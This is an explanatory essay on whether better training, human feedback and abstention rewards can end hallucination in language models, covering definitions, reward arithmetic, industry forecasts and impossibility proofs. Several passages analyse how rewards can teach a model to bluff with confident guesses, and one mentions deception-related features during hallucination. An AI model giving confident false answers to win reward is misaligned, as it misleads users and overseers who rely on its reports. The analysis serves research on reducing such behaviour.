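# Whether better training and human feedback can solve AI hallucination

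## What hallucination means and how language models are trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

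Each reply is plausible because it is a real date in the requested format, but all of them are false. None is worded as a guess, although the prompt allowed the model not to answer.

Researchers disagree about whether better training can end such answers. Some expect training with human feedback to do it, others think hallucination is inherent in the technology, and others blame tests that reward guessing. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount of it arises because people mean different things by "hallucination" and "solved".

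### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of hallucination differ in their details. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, includes confidence in its definition, under which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also count logical contradictions and fabrications that lack a reliable basis. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the term. A definition that covers most of the literature is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

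That leaves out many ordinary errors. "Greatings. How kan eye help?", a sample error in the paper by Kalai and colleagues, is misspelled but makes no false claim about the world. The line between hallucinations and other errors is not sharp, though. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as a hallucination, but it could also be called a counting error.

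An abstention differs from a wrong answer because it asserts nothing false, though it may disappoint the user. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 hard factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. A sample wrong answer is 28.0, and a sample abstention reads, "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table".

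To lie is to say something you believe is false, intending to mislead. When Hindustan Times' *Hallucination in machines* asked ChatGPT about this, the chatbot replied that it does not intentionally deceive. That reply is weak evidence, because the same process that produces hallucinations produced it. Whether anything inside a model corresponds to a belief that contradicts its output is an empirical question, and researchers have ways of investigating it.

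Researchers also distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied text. An answer can have either without the other. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), a writer on web search describes asking Perplexity, a chatbot that answers from pages it retrieves, for industry news. It reported that Google had just released a "Perspective" update in September 2025, but no such update existed. Perplexity had taken the story from two marketing blogs that had both published AI-generated fabrications, so its answer was faithful to its sources but false. A contract summary is factual but unfaithful if it adds a true fact that the contract does not contain. The argument about training mostly concerns factuality, and mostly in the closed-book setting, where the model answers from its own parameters without search or documents.

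### Rival names

Almost nobody defends "hallucination" as an accurate term. It comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, and a language model answering a question about a birthday isn't perceiving anything. The proposed replacements matter because each implies a theory of what has gone wrong.

Müller and colleagues report that the philosopher Michael Hicks and his co-authors argue that the model is indifferent to truth, whereas "hallucination" suggests that it misperceives. This indifference is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. The choice of word also affects who gets blamed. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, argues that people are often not responsible for their hallucinations,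 whereas everyone knows who is responsible for bullshit.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander prefers the term "guess" to "hallucination". A pupil who does not know who invented the cotton gin loses nothing by writing "Thomas Edison" if a blank also earns no marks. Most pupils would not invent a whole essay with sources, because being caught is embarrassing. Embarrassment does not deter a model, and Alexander claims that training has made guessing its best policy. If he is right, the remedy is to change what training rewards.

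Several of his readers at Astral Codex Ten argued for "confabulation" instead. One quoted the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying", in which a patient fills a gap in memory with a false account without being aware of doing so. A person who guesses, by contrast, knows that the answer is shaky. Alexander had originally wanted to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" because researchers find features related to deception active in a model while it hallucinates. A reader answered that brain activity also differs between true and false memories in people who sincerely endorse both, so an internal difference does not show awareness. That objection seems fair. "Confabulation" implies that a model cannot detect when it is making up an answer, while "guess" implies that it can, and only experiments can decide between them. Lamba and colleagues use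 the comparison with confabulation as an explanatory analogy and claim no equivalence with human cognition.

### How developers train a model

Training comes in stages, and each stage scores the model by a different rule.

In pre-training, the model starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually follows, the penalty is −log *p*, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that *p* would have been larger. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text fluently. OpenAI points out that the text carries no labels for true and false, so the model has only examples of what people write.

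In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is higher the less probability it gave the actual one. Alexander's claim that training does not punish wrong guesses is therefore not quite right for this stage, as one of his readers noticed. Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 days gives a loss of log 365, or about 5.9 (in natural logarithms), while putting 90% on one arbitrary day gives an average loss of about 8.2. So pre-training pushes the model towards probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The problem arises when the model writes, because it must give one date, and the sentence "he was born on 3 July" looks the same whether the probability behind it was 1 in 365 or nearly 1.

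A base model is awkward to use, since it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on good replies to sample prompts, written by people or other models. Training applies the same penalty as before to those replies, so the model learns to imitate them. When a reply includes a specific fact that the model's parameters do not hold, imitation means producing that fact anyway. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and co-authors in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination and later raised it.

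The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the usual formulation it gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so its scores favour true answers only to the extent that raters could recognise the truth and cared about it.

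The newest large ingredient is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can compare the result with a key or run a set of tests, and no rater is necessary. A correct result earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Developers rely on this kind of reward to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the way in which the company trains its current models to reason. In practice the stages overlap and developers mix several kinds of reward, but the simple sequence is good enough to see the differences. Applied to the question about coal coke, the rules come out like this:

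| Stage | What the training favours | "24.8" (right) | "28.0" (wrong) | "I'm not certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | High probability for the text that actually follows | Favoured where the text has the correct figure | Favoured only where the text has this mistake | Favoured where the text has it, which is rare in reference works |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Likeness to the sample answer | Favoured if the writer gave it | Favoured only if the writer erred | Favoured only if the writer gave it |
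| RLHF | A high score from the reward model | Usually high | Can be high if raters did not check | Depends on how raters treat admitted ignorance |
| Checked answers | A match with the key | 1 | 0 | 0, unless the designer scores it separately |

Only training on checked answers compares the model's reply directly with an answer key. But in its simplest form, this training gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score of zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

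### Calibration

A model that could tell a well-founded answer, such as 24.8, from a guess, such as 28.0, would have a basis for deciding when to abstain. The relevant property is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 of them are right. If only 50 are right, the model is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident.

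A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it guesses a random date for every birthday and gives each guess a confidence of 1 in 365, it is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong. A user could still work with it, because they can see from the low confidence that they shouldn't rely on the guesses.

The word "calibration" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the example above, it concerns confidence in particular answers, which a model may state in words. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use it for a statistical property of the base model, roughly that the probabilities it gives to groups of texts agree with how often such texts occur. Their title sounds paradoxical only under the first meaning. A model can also have good internal probabilities without conveying them to the user, as Müller and colleagues note.

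### Right, wrong or abstained

When asked a factual question with one correct answer, a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or abstains (some tests add "partly right"). The shares of these outcomes sum to 100%, so a model can reduce its share of wrong answers either by getting more questions right or by abstaining on more of those it would have got wrong.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions, clearly show the effect of abstention. Wrong answers fell from 75% of all questions with o4-mini to 26% with the later gpt-5-thinking-mini. This was because the newer model declined to answer about half the questions, and its share of right answers was slightly lower too.

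Results on AA-Omniscience illustrate the other route. Jackson and colleagues found GPT-5 right on 39% of questions. They reported a "hallucination rate" of 81%, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 68% right with a net score (right minus wrong) of 46, so about 22% wrong. The company had removed questions that models found too easy, so the comparison is rough and, if anything, biased against the newer model. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate works out at about 69%. Most of the improvement came from knowing more, as Fable 5.1 still usually gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

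| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| AA-Omniscience (2025) | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | about 49% | about 12% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (2026) | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores. By these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many false statements. Which model has come closer to solving hallucination depends on whether the goal is more correct answers or fewer false statements.

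### What "solved" can mean

If the only requirement is that a model never states a falsehood, a model that always says "I don't know" meets it. Such a model would score 0 on AA-Omniscience's main index, and Jackson and colleagues observe that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain. Müller and colleagues describe a proof by Xu and co-authors that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. That proof counts any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, even a harmless "I don't know", so it conflicts with OpenAI's claim less than it appears to.

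Engineers and customers tend to mean something looser, that false statements are rare enough for the job. Alexander has this in mind when he writes that companies bring the rate down to "acceptable" levels before release. The acceptable level varies enormously with the job. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent experts and papers, and confirmed, according to Hindustan Times, that it had used GPT-4o to help draft it. A handful of inventions was too many for that report, though someone collecting ideas for a novel would hardly notice them.

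People also compare models with humans, and consider the problem solved when a model makes no more false statements than a competent person would in its place. Using this standard requires deciding who that person is and whether they may look things up. It also permits a good deal of error, since competent people misremember.

The last sense concerns confidence, and it allows a model to be wrong as long as it does not sound surer than it has reason to be. An assistant that marked 100 claims as 70% likely and got 30 of them wrong would fully meet this standard, but those 30 errors would violate the standard of no falsehoods.

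## The case that human feedback will teach models to stop

In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known prediction that feedback will cure hallucination. He was speaking on Eye on A.I. (2023), a podcast hosted by Craig Smith, a former New York Times journalist. Smith had asked a GPT model about himself. The model correctly identified him as a journalist and named the newspapers he had worked for, but it also listed awards he had never won. Smith asked Sutskever what OpenAI was doing about this.

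In the Eye on A.I. transcript *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*, Sutskever begins by arguing that language models learn about the world and not just statistical patterns. To predict text well, he says, a model must capture more and more of whatever produced the text. His example is that a model trained only on text still represents purple as closer to blue than to red.

Sutskever says such a model makes up awards because pre-training is very good for learning about the world but less good for producing outputs. He mentions technical reasons for this but doesn't explain them. One likely reason is that the model has to write down a single answer however unsure it is, as with the birthdays.

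RLHF works directly on a model's outputs, and Sutskever was "quite hopeful" that simply improving this step would teach models not to hallucinate. On whether they really would learn this, he said, "Let's find out". A little later he thought there was quite a high chance that the approach would deal with hallucinations completely.

This was a forecast about an experiment that OpenAI was already running, and he gave no number or date. He also left the method somewhat open, speaking of human teachers "or some other variant". *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success* (2023), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported the same confidence. But according to Turing Post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not think human feedback alone would be enough.

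### What the argument assumes

Sutskever was talking on a podcast and did not set his argument out in steps. It seems to rest on five assumptions:

- After pre-training, the model already has the knowledge it needs.
- The model can tell when a piece of knowledge is missing.
- Raters can recognise a falsehood when they see one.
- What the model learns from rated answers carries over to new questions.
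- People with AI tools to help them can supply enough feedback.

Sutskever told Smith that pre-trained models already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality. That can't be literally true, because no model can learn a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text. But the argument still works if the model knows enough to be useful and can abstain on the rest. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, said on the podcast Talk RL that language models know "a vastly superhuman amount" but produce plausible nonsense when prompted the wrong way. If a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another falsely, training could remove the false answer without adding any facts.

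The case depends more on the assumption that a model can detect when it lacks a fact. If nothing inside a model differed between recalling a fact and making one up, training would have no signal to link to "I don't know". It could make the model hedge more on everything or refuse whole topics, but it could not make the model abstain only on the questions it would get wrong.

A more obvious worry is that raters may miss false statements. The bad outputs Sutskever mentions are inappropriate or make no sense, and a rater can spot both kinds by reading them, but a false date looks like a true one. Smith could correct the story about his awards because it was about his own life, whereas a rater OpenAI had hired would have had to look it up.

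One remedy is to make the model cite its sources. In 2021 Schulman and his colleagues built WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web and wrote answers with citations. Many of its questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and covered science, history and current events. The raters did not necessarily know anything about these topics, and Schulman told Talk RL that judging the answers would have been really hard without the citations. With them, a rater could open the source and see whether it supported the statement. This checks faithfulness to the source, so it helps with factuality only as far as the source is reliable.

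Schulman said that a large set of ratings with occasional mistakes can be as good as a smaller, clean one, and that he worried more about raters' consistent biases. Raters often prefer longer answers, for example, and a model trained on their choices becomes wordy. Mitchell writes in a Stanford dissertation that annotators will often prefer a more eloquent answer to a more factual one, a bias that bears directly on hallucination. Collecting more ratings of the same kind teaches the reward model such a bias more precisely instead of cancelling it out.

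Nobody can rate answers to every possible question, so the lesson also has to generalise. Sutskever compares the process to education, in which the model comes to know that hallucination is never acceptable. But a model could draw several lessons from a correction to Smith's biography. It might learn not to state things it has no grounds for, as the trainers want, or it might learn to be careful about journalists and prizes.

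Smith doubted that an army of human trainers would be efficient. Sutskever replied that the trainers already used AI tools, that the tools did most of the work, and that people had to stay involved for oversight. WebGPT shows why trainers need such help. Schulman said that a rater might spend half an hour comparing two answers, and that OpenAI then used only one bit of information from the comparison, which was whether the first or second answer was better. His team had also collected separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but these barely improved the results.

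### Schulman's account of imitation

A month after Sutskever's interview, Schulman gave a more precise version of the argument in a talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Schulman, 2023). His argument starts from the question of why fine-tuning a model on true sample answers would teach it to say false things.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and writes the answer. If the training set contains the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and that fact is in the graph, the model learns to find it and report it. The set might also contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If that film is not in the graph, training still pushes the model to write a film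 title, so the correct answer teaches it to produce titles of films it has no information about.

The people who write the sample answers cannot easily prevent this, because they do not know which facts the model has learned. If they write "I don't know" to be safe, they will sometimes do so for questions the model could answer, which trains it to withhold correct answers. Copying a stronger model's answers has the same flaw. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often, because they would learn to answer as readily as ChatGPT without having all its facts.

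In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg retold the argument at greater length and said that it "provably holds". That seems too strong. As he acknowledges, the model might just memorise "Solo", which would do no harm. A reader also objected that when fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters, it may add the new fact to the graph. There are rival explanations too. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that a main cause was interference between new facts and similar old ones, although they counted only errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before.

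In Schulman's account, reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model writes its own answers and is scored on whether they are right. The trainer has to know the name of the film, but not whether the model has that fact. Over thousands of film questions, answering earns points when the model has the fact and usually loses them when it has to invent a title. If anything inside the model differs between these two situations, training can use that difference to teach the model when to answer and when to abstain.

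Schulman still wanted some imitation first. Sample answers can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do these things. Goldberg explains that the order matters because a trainer can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. He also warns that a model may learn to say it far too often.

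### The reward scheme in numbers

For this to work, the rewards have to favor honesty over guessing. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for an abstention and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer, though he adds that this is not easy to get right. The idea predates ChatGPT, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and co-authors with a similar three-way reward in 2019.

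*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used +2 for a correct answer, −3 for an incorrect one and 0 for an abstention. Schulman's version also needs scores for hedged answers, such as "I think it was Solo, but I'm not sure". The table gives these +1 if right and −1 if wrong, which are illustrative values rather than his. The last three columns show the average score when the model's answer has a 90%, 60% or 20% chance of being right.

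| Reply | If right | If wrong | 90% chance | 60% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | +2 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Hedged answer | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance of being right, a confident answer earns an average of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, and a hedged answer earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A model that maximises this reward will therefore abstain when *p* is below 50%, hedge when it is between 50% and about 67%, and answer confidently when it is higher.

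Small changes to the scheme can undo this. Kang and colleagues also tried a version in which a model lost 3 points for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess averages −1.75, which is better than abstaining with this penalty (−3) but worse than abstaining without it (0). On unfamiliar questions, the models they trained with the abstention penalty increasingly guessed, while those they trained without it increasingly abstained.

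The scheme also depends heavily on raters catching errors. Suppose they miss half of all false answers and score them as if they were true. A confident wrong answer then loses only half a point on average, and a hedged wrong answer loses nothing. Abstaining never beats hedging, and answering confidently is worthwhile once the chance of being right exceeds one in three. These rewards would train the model to bluff, even though the raters catch half of its errors.

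Schulman saw much of this difficulty. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, so it could predict which of two answers a rater would prefer but gave little indication of how much better that answer was. If 88% of raters prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, the abstention scores about 2 points higher whether the wrong answer is a film title or a drug dose, but the scheme in the table requires a larger gap for a worse error.

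Long answers are also hard to rate because they are rarely false throughout. There may be one mistake in 100 lines of code, or a statement that is misleading but not wrong. Raters may also lack the information to check a claim. Schulman said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He hoped that other AI models could help check answers, since labellers were finding it hard to keep up. He also said on Talk RL that he expected a complete fix to be challenging. Schulman is therefore more cautious than Sutskever. He explains how reinforcement learning could teach a model the limits of its knowledge, but he doesn't promise that RLHF as OpenAI practised it would do so.

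### Habib's argument from calibration

Raza Habib, co-founder of the London startup Humanloop, was optimistic for a different reason. He told a conference panel in April 2024 that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers fine-tune them on human preferences, meaning that their confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether it is true. "We then train them on human preferences and undo this," he said (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*).

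If Habib is right, pre-training already supplies the signal Schulman's scheme needs to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Developers would then have to preserve that signal while making models easier to steer, which should be less difficult than creating it from scratch.

It supports Sutskever only awkwardly, though, because the training he expected to cure hallucination is the same training that Habib blames for damaging calibration. The two views are compatible if the fault lies in what raters reward. Raters who mark down every "I'm not sure" will teach a model to sound sure, but rewarding justified doubt might preserve its calibration. In that case, more feedback of the existing kind would make the problem worse, and solving it would depend on changing what raters reward.

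Habib's prediction was also more modest than Sutskever's. Sutskever was talking about eliminating hallucinations completely. Habib predicted better calibration, which can warn users about shaky answers but does not make a model know more. He did not think models needed a solution to be useful, since people already cope with search engines that return a list of links instead of an answer. He also thought some invention was desirable, because a model has to be able to make conjectures to help create new knowledge.

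### The forecasts

Sutskever said only that we would find out "pretty soon". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific in Delhi in June 2023. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*, describes how Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, asked Altman about hallucination. A single hallucinated ingredient can ruin a dish. Altman thought the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. He added that models would have to learn when a user wants creativity and when they want accuracy.

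Altman's predicted window ran from December 2024 to June 2025. In April 2024, Habib was pressed for a date and said "Within a year", meaning by April 2025. Bill Gates was also optimistic in July 2023, but he said only that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time".

As worded, neither dated forecast came true. In May 2025, after Habib's deadline and just before the end of Altman's window, DeepSeek-V3 was still giving Adam Kalai three different false birthdays. People were still talking about hallucination, and OpenAI's researchers published their paper on why language models hallucinate later that year. Whether the problem is in a "much, much better place" is harder to judge, because models can improve a lot while users trust them with harder work and complain as much as before.

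The missed dates are weaker evidence about the argument itself, because a forecast can fail even if the method works, when companies are slow to use it or reward the wrong things. Still, Sutskever had hoped that *simply* improving the RLHF step would be enough. OpenAI had strong reasons to improve it and two years to do it, which makes it less likely that the fix was simple.

### From no falsehoods to human level

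A related claim is that better training will bring models to human level on factual tasks. Schulman came closest to predicting this when he said on Talk RL that he expected AI to be better than humans at most of their current jobs in "five years or so". Many of those jobs depend on getting facts right, but he was not predicting anything about hallucination. Sutskever, Altman and Habib did not use human performance as a benchmark in their forecasts.

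The claim follows fairly naturally from his other views. If a model has far more knowledge than any person and errs mostly by answering when it should not, then training it to abstain might be enough to put it ahead. Suppose that on 100 hard questions, a person gets 30 right and 10 wrong and leaves 60 blank, while a model gets 60 right and 35 wrong and leaves 5 blank. If training turned 25 of the model's errors into abstentions without losing any right answers, the model would have twice as many right answers as the person and no more wrong ones, even though the training had added no new facts.

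This target is easier than Sutskever's in one respect, because it allows the model 10 false answers. But it is also harder, because a model that abstained on every question would meet Sutskever's target without matching a person who knows 30 of the answers. A model could therefore reach human level and still hallucinate, or stop hallucinating and be much less useful than a competent human.

### What evidence can test

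Researchers can test most of the assumptions behind the argument on existing models. They can check whether a model has the knowledge by asking a question in many ways and seeing whether the right answer ever appears. To find out whether the model can detect gaps in its knowledge, they can compare its confidence with its accuracy, or look for internal differences between answers it recalls and answers it invents. Fact-checking the replies that raters preferred shows how well raters recognise falsehoods. To learn whether abstention generalises, researchers can train a model to abstain on one subject and test it on another.

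The assumption that there can be enough feedback is harder to test, because a defender can always say that a failed attempt used too little feedback or the wrong kind. No finite test could confirm Sutskever's "completely". Even if a model answered 1,000 questions without a falsehood, its true error rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

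## The case that hallucination is built into language models

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected forecasts like Sutskever's and Altman's, telling O'Brien in August 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". Other researchers have reached the same conclusion through very different arguments, several of them mathematical proofs. These arguments rule out quite different things, and refuting one may not refute the others.

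### Words without a world

Bender describes a language model as a system for estimating how likely different strings of words are, given some text. Spell checkers and translation programs also use such systems, but a human author supplies the content. A chatbot composes whole passages by the same method, so in her view it makes everything up, including its true statements, and is correct only "by chance".

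LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focus more on what the model lacks. LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the world, and according to Turing Post he believes developers have to change the underlying architecture. Marcus argues that a model stores how words go together and keeps no separate record of people and things. On this account, a language model has no file in which to check whether Craig Smith won an award, as a biographer might.

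The natural reply is Sutskever's claim that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it. Addition makes this plausible. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and a model that has seen a few thousand of them can predict the answers to the rest only if it has learned something that works like addition.

Models are also right too often for chance, in the ordinary sense, to explain it. Hardly anyone would guess an answer like 24.8 million Btu by luck, yet Claude Fable 5.1 gets most AA-Omniscience questions right. Bender may mean only that training never aims at truth, so true answers are a by-product. That is a fair description of pre-training, but not of training on checked answers.

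Still, Sutskever's reply supports his forecast less than it seems to. Understanding how the world works helps a model with facts that follow from a pattern, but Adam Kalai's birth in autumn doesn't follow from one, so the model needs a record of it. Bender also made a narrower prediction that is harder to dismiss. She said that even if developers tune models to be right more often, the remaining failures will probably be obscure ones that readers find harder to notice. Feedback from raters would tend to have this effect because it removes the errors they catch.

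### Errors that add up

Even some developers accept a mild version of Bender's point. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that models are designed to predict the next word and so will do it inaccurately at "some rate". LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that any such rate makes long answers almost certain to go wrong. Suppose that each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off the correct path, that these chances are independent, and that an answer that leaves the path never returns to it. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.01 and *n* is 100, the probability is about 37%.

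| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to cluster, because a model trained on a lot of text about someone will get most of that person's biography right, while one trained on none may make up all of it. Suppose one answer in 20 has errors in a fifth of its tokens and the other 19 have none. The average error rate per token is still 1%, but 95% of the answers are right instead of 37%.

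The assumption that a model can't recover matters even more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, but after a mistake it has a 10% chance at each later token of correcting it. The chance that the answer ends with an uncorrected mistake then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, however long the answer gets.

Reasoning models give a rough test of the formula. They often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before a correct result, which would be almost impossible if 1% of tokens were fatal errors. Either the fatal error rate is far lower than 1% or the models recover from many of their mistakes. If the rate is about 0.007%, low enough for half of 10,000-token chains to succeed, the formula predicts that over 99% of 100-token answers will be right, which makes it a weak argument against ordinary chatbots.

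A model can recover only if it can notice its mistake. In a calculation, a later step may expose an earlier slip, but rereading "he was born on 3 July" won't expose an error if the model has no information about the birthday. Compounding doesn't explain that kind of error, or o4-mini's many wrong answers on SimpleQA, because the answers are only a few tokens long. LeCun's formula is best read as a warning about long answers from a model that can't check itself.

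### The diagonal proof

A more ambitious argument comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't calculate in principle. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that any model a computer can run will sometimes hallucinate, whatever its architecture or training.

The argument starts with a formal world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function *f* that a computer could calculate. Developers train the model by showing it inputs with their correct outputs, for as long as they like. The model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input. One mismatch at each stage is enough, even though there are infinitely many inputs.

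The proof then constructs an *f* that no model on a given list can match. Xu and colleagues number the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and they number all possible inputs as well. They look at what model 0 answers to question 0 and define the correct answer as something different. They do the same for model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down the diagonal of the table. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

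| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | **yes** |
| Correct answer, by construction | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained version is on the list too. Xu and colleagues get infinitely many errors by defining the correct answer to question *i* as one that none of the models from 0 to *i* gives. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the method to models that output probabilities by defining each model's most probable answer as incorrect.

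The mathematics seems sound, but it shows only that for any computable model there is some possible set of correct answers on which the model errs. The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, much as an examiner could write the answer key after collecting the papers. It therefore does not establish that a model errs about the actual world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the proof, acknowledges that it assumes a true function outside the list of models.

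Xu and colleagues apply their formal result to the real world by saying that the formal world is part of it. They also name real tasks that are too hard for current models. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^*n* steps, which is over a million for *n* = 20, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once *n* is large enough. But getting a birthday wrong has nothing to do with tasks like this, and the proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong or on which everyday questions.

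Researchers disagree about whether the theorem applies to models with outside help. Xu and colleagues say that it does not apply to a model that draws on a search engine or a database, because such a model learns about *f* from more than its training examples. Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) claim in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that even fact-checking cannot eliminate hallucination. In a strict sense they are right, since a model with a fixed, computable fact-checker is itself a computable system, and one can construct a new *f* that the pair gets wrong. But the same argument applies to any computer program, which suggests that the theorem has little to do with language models in particular.

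In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says the proof appears accurate but is too broad to explain why a model makes up a particular thing. He adds that the problem is wider than the proof shows, since models also hallucinate when the request is simple. He thinks nothing can guarantee that generated text is true, and he recommends pairing models with verifiers.

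### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal result and strengthen it by showing that a single set of correct answers can make every computable model err infinitely often. They argue that this does not matter in practice because an infinite set of errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users would encounter one only about once in a million questions.

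Their main theorem says that a suitable training method can reduce the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. The method needs enough training data with correct answers, and the training questions must follow the same distribution as users' questions. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the training method, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

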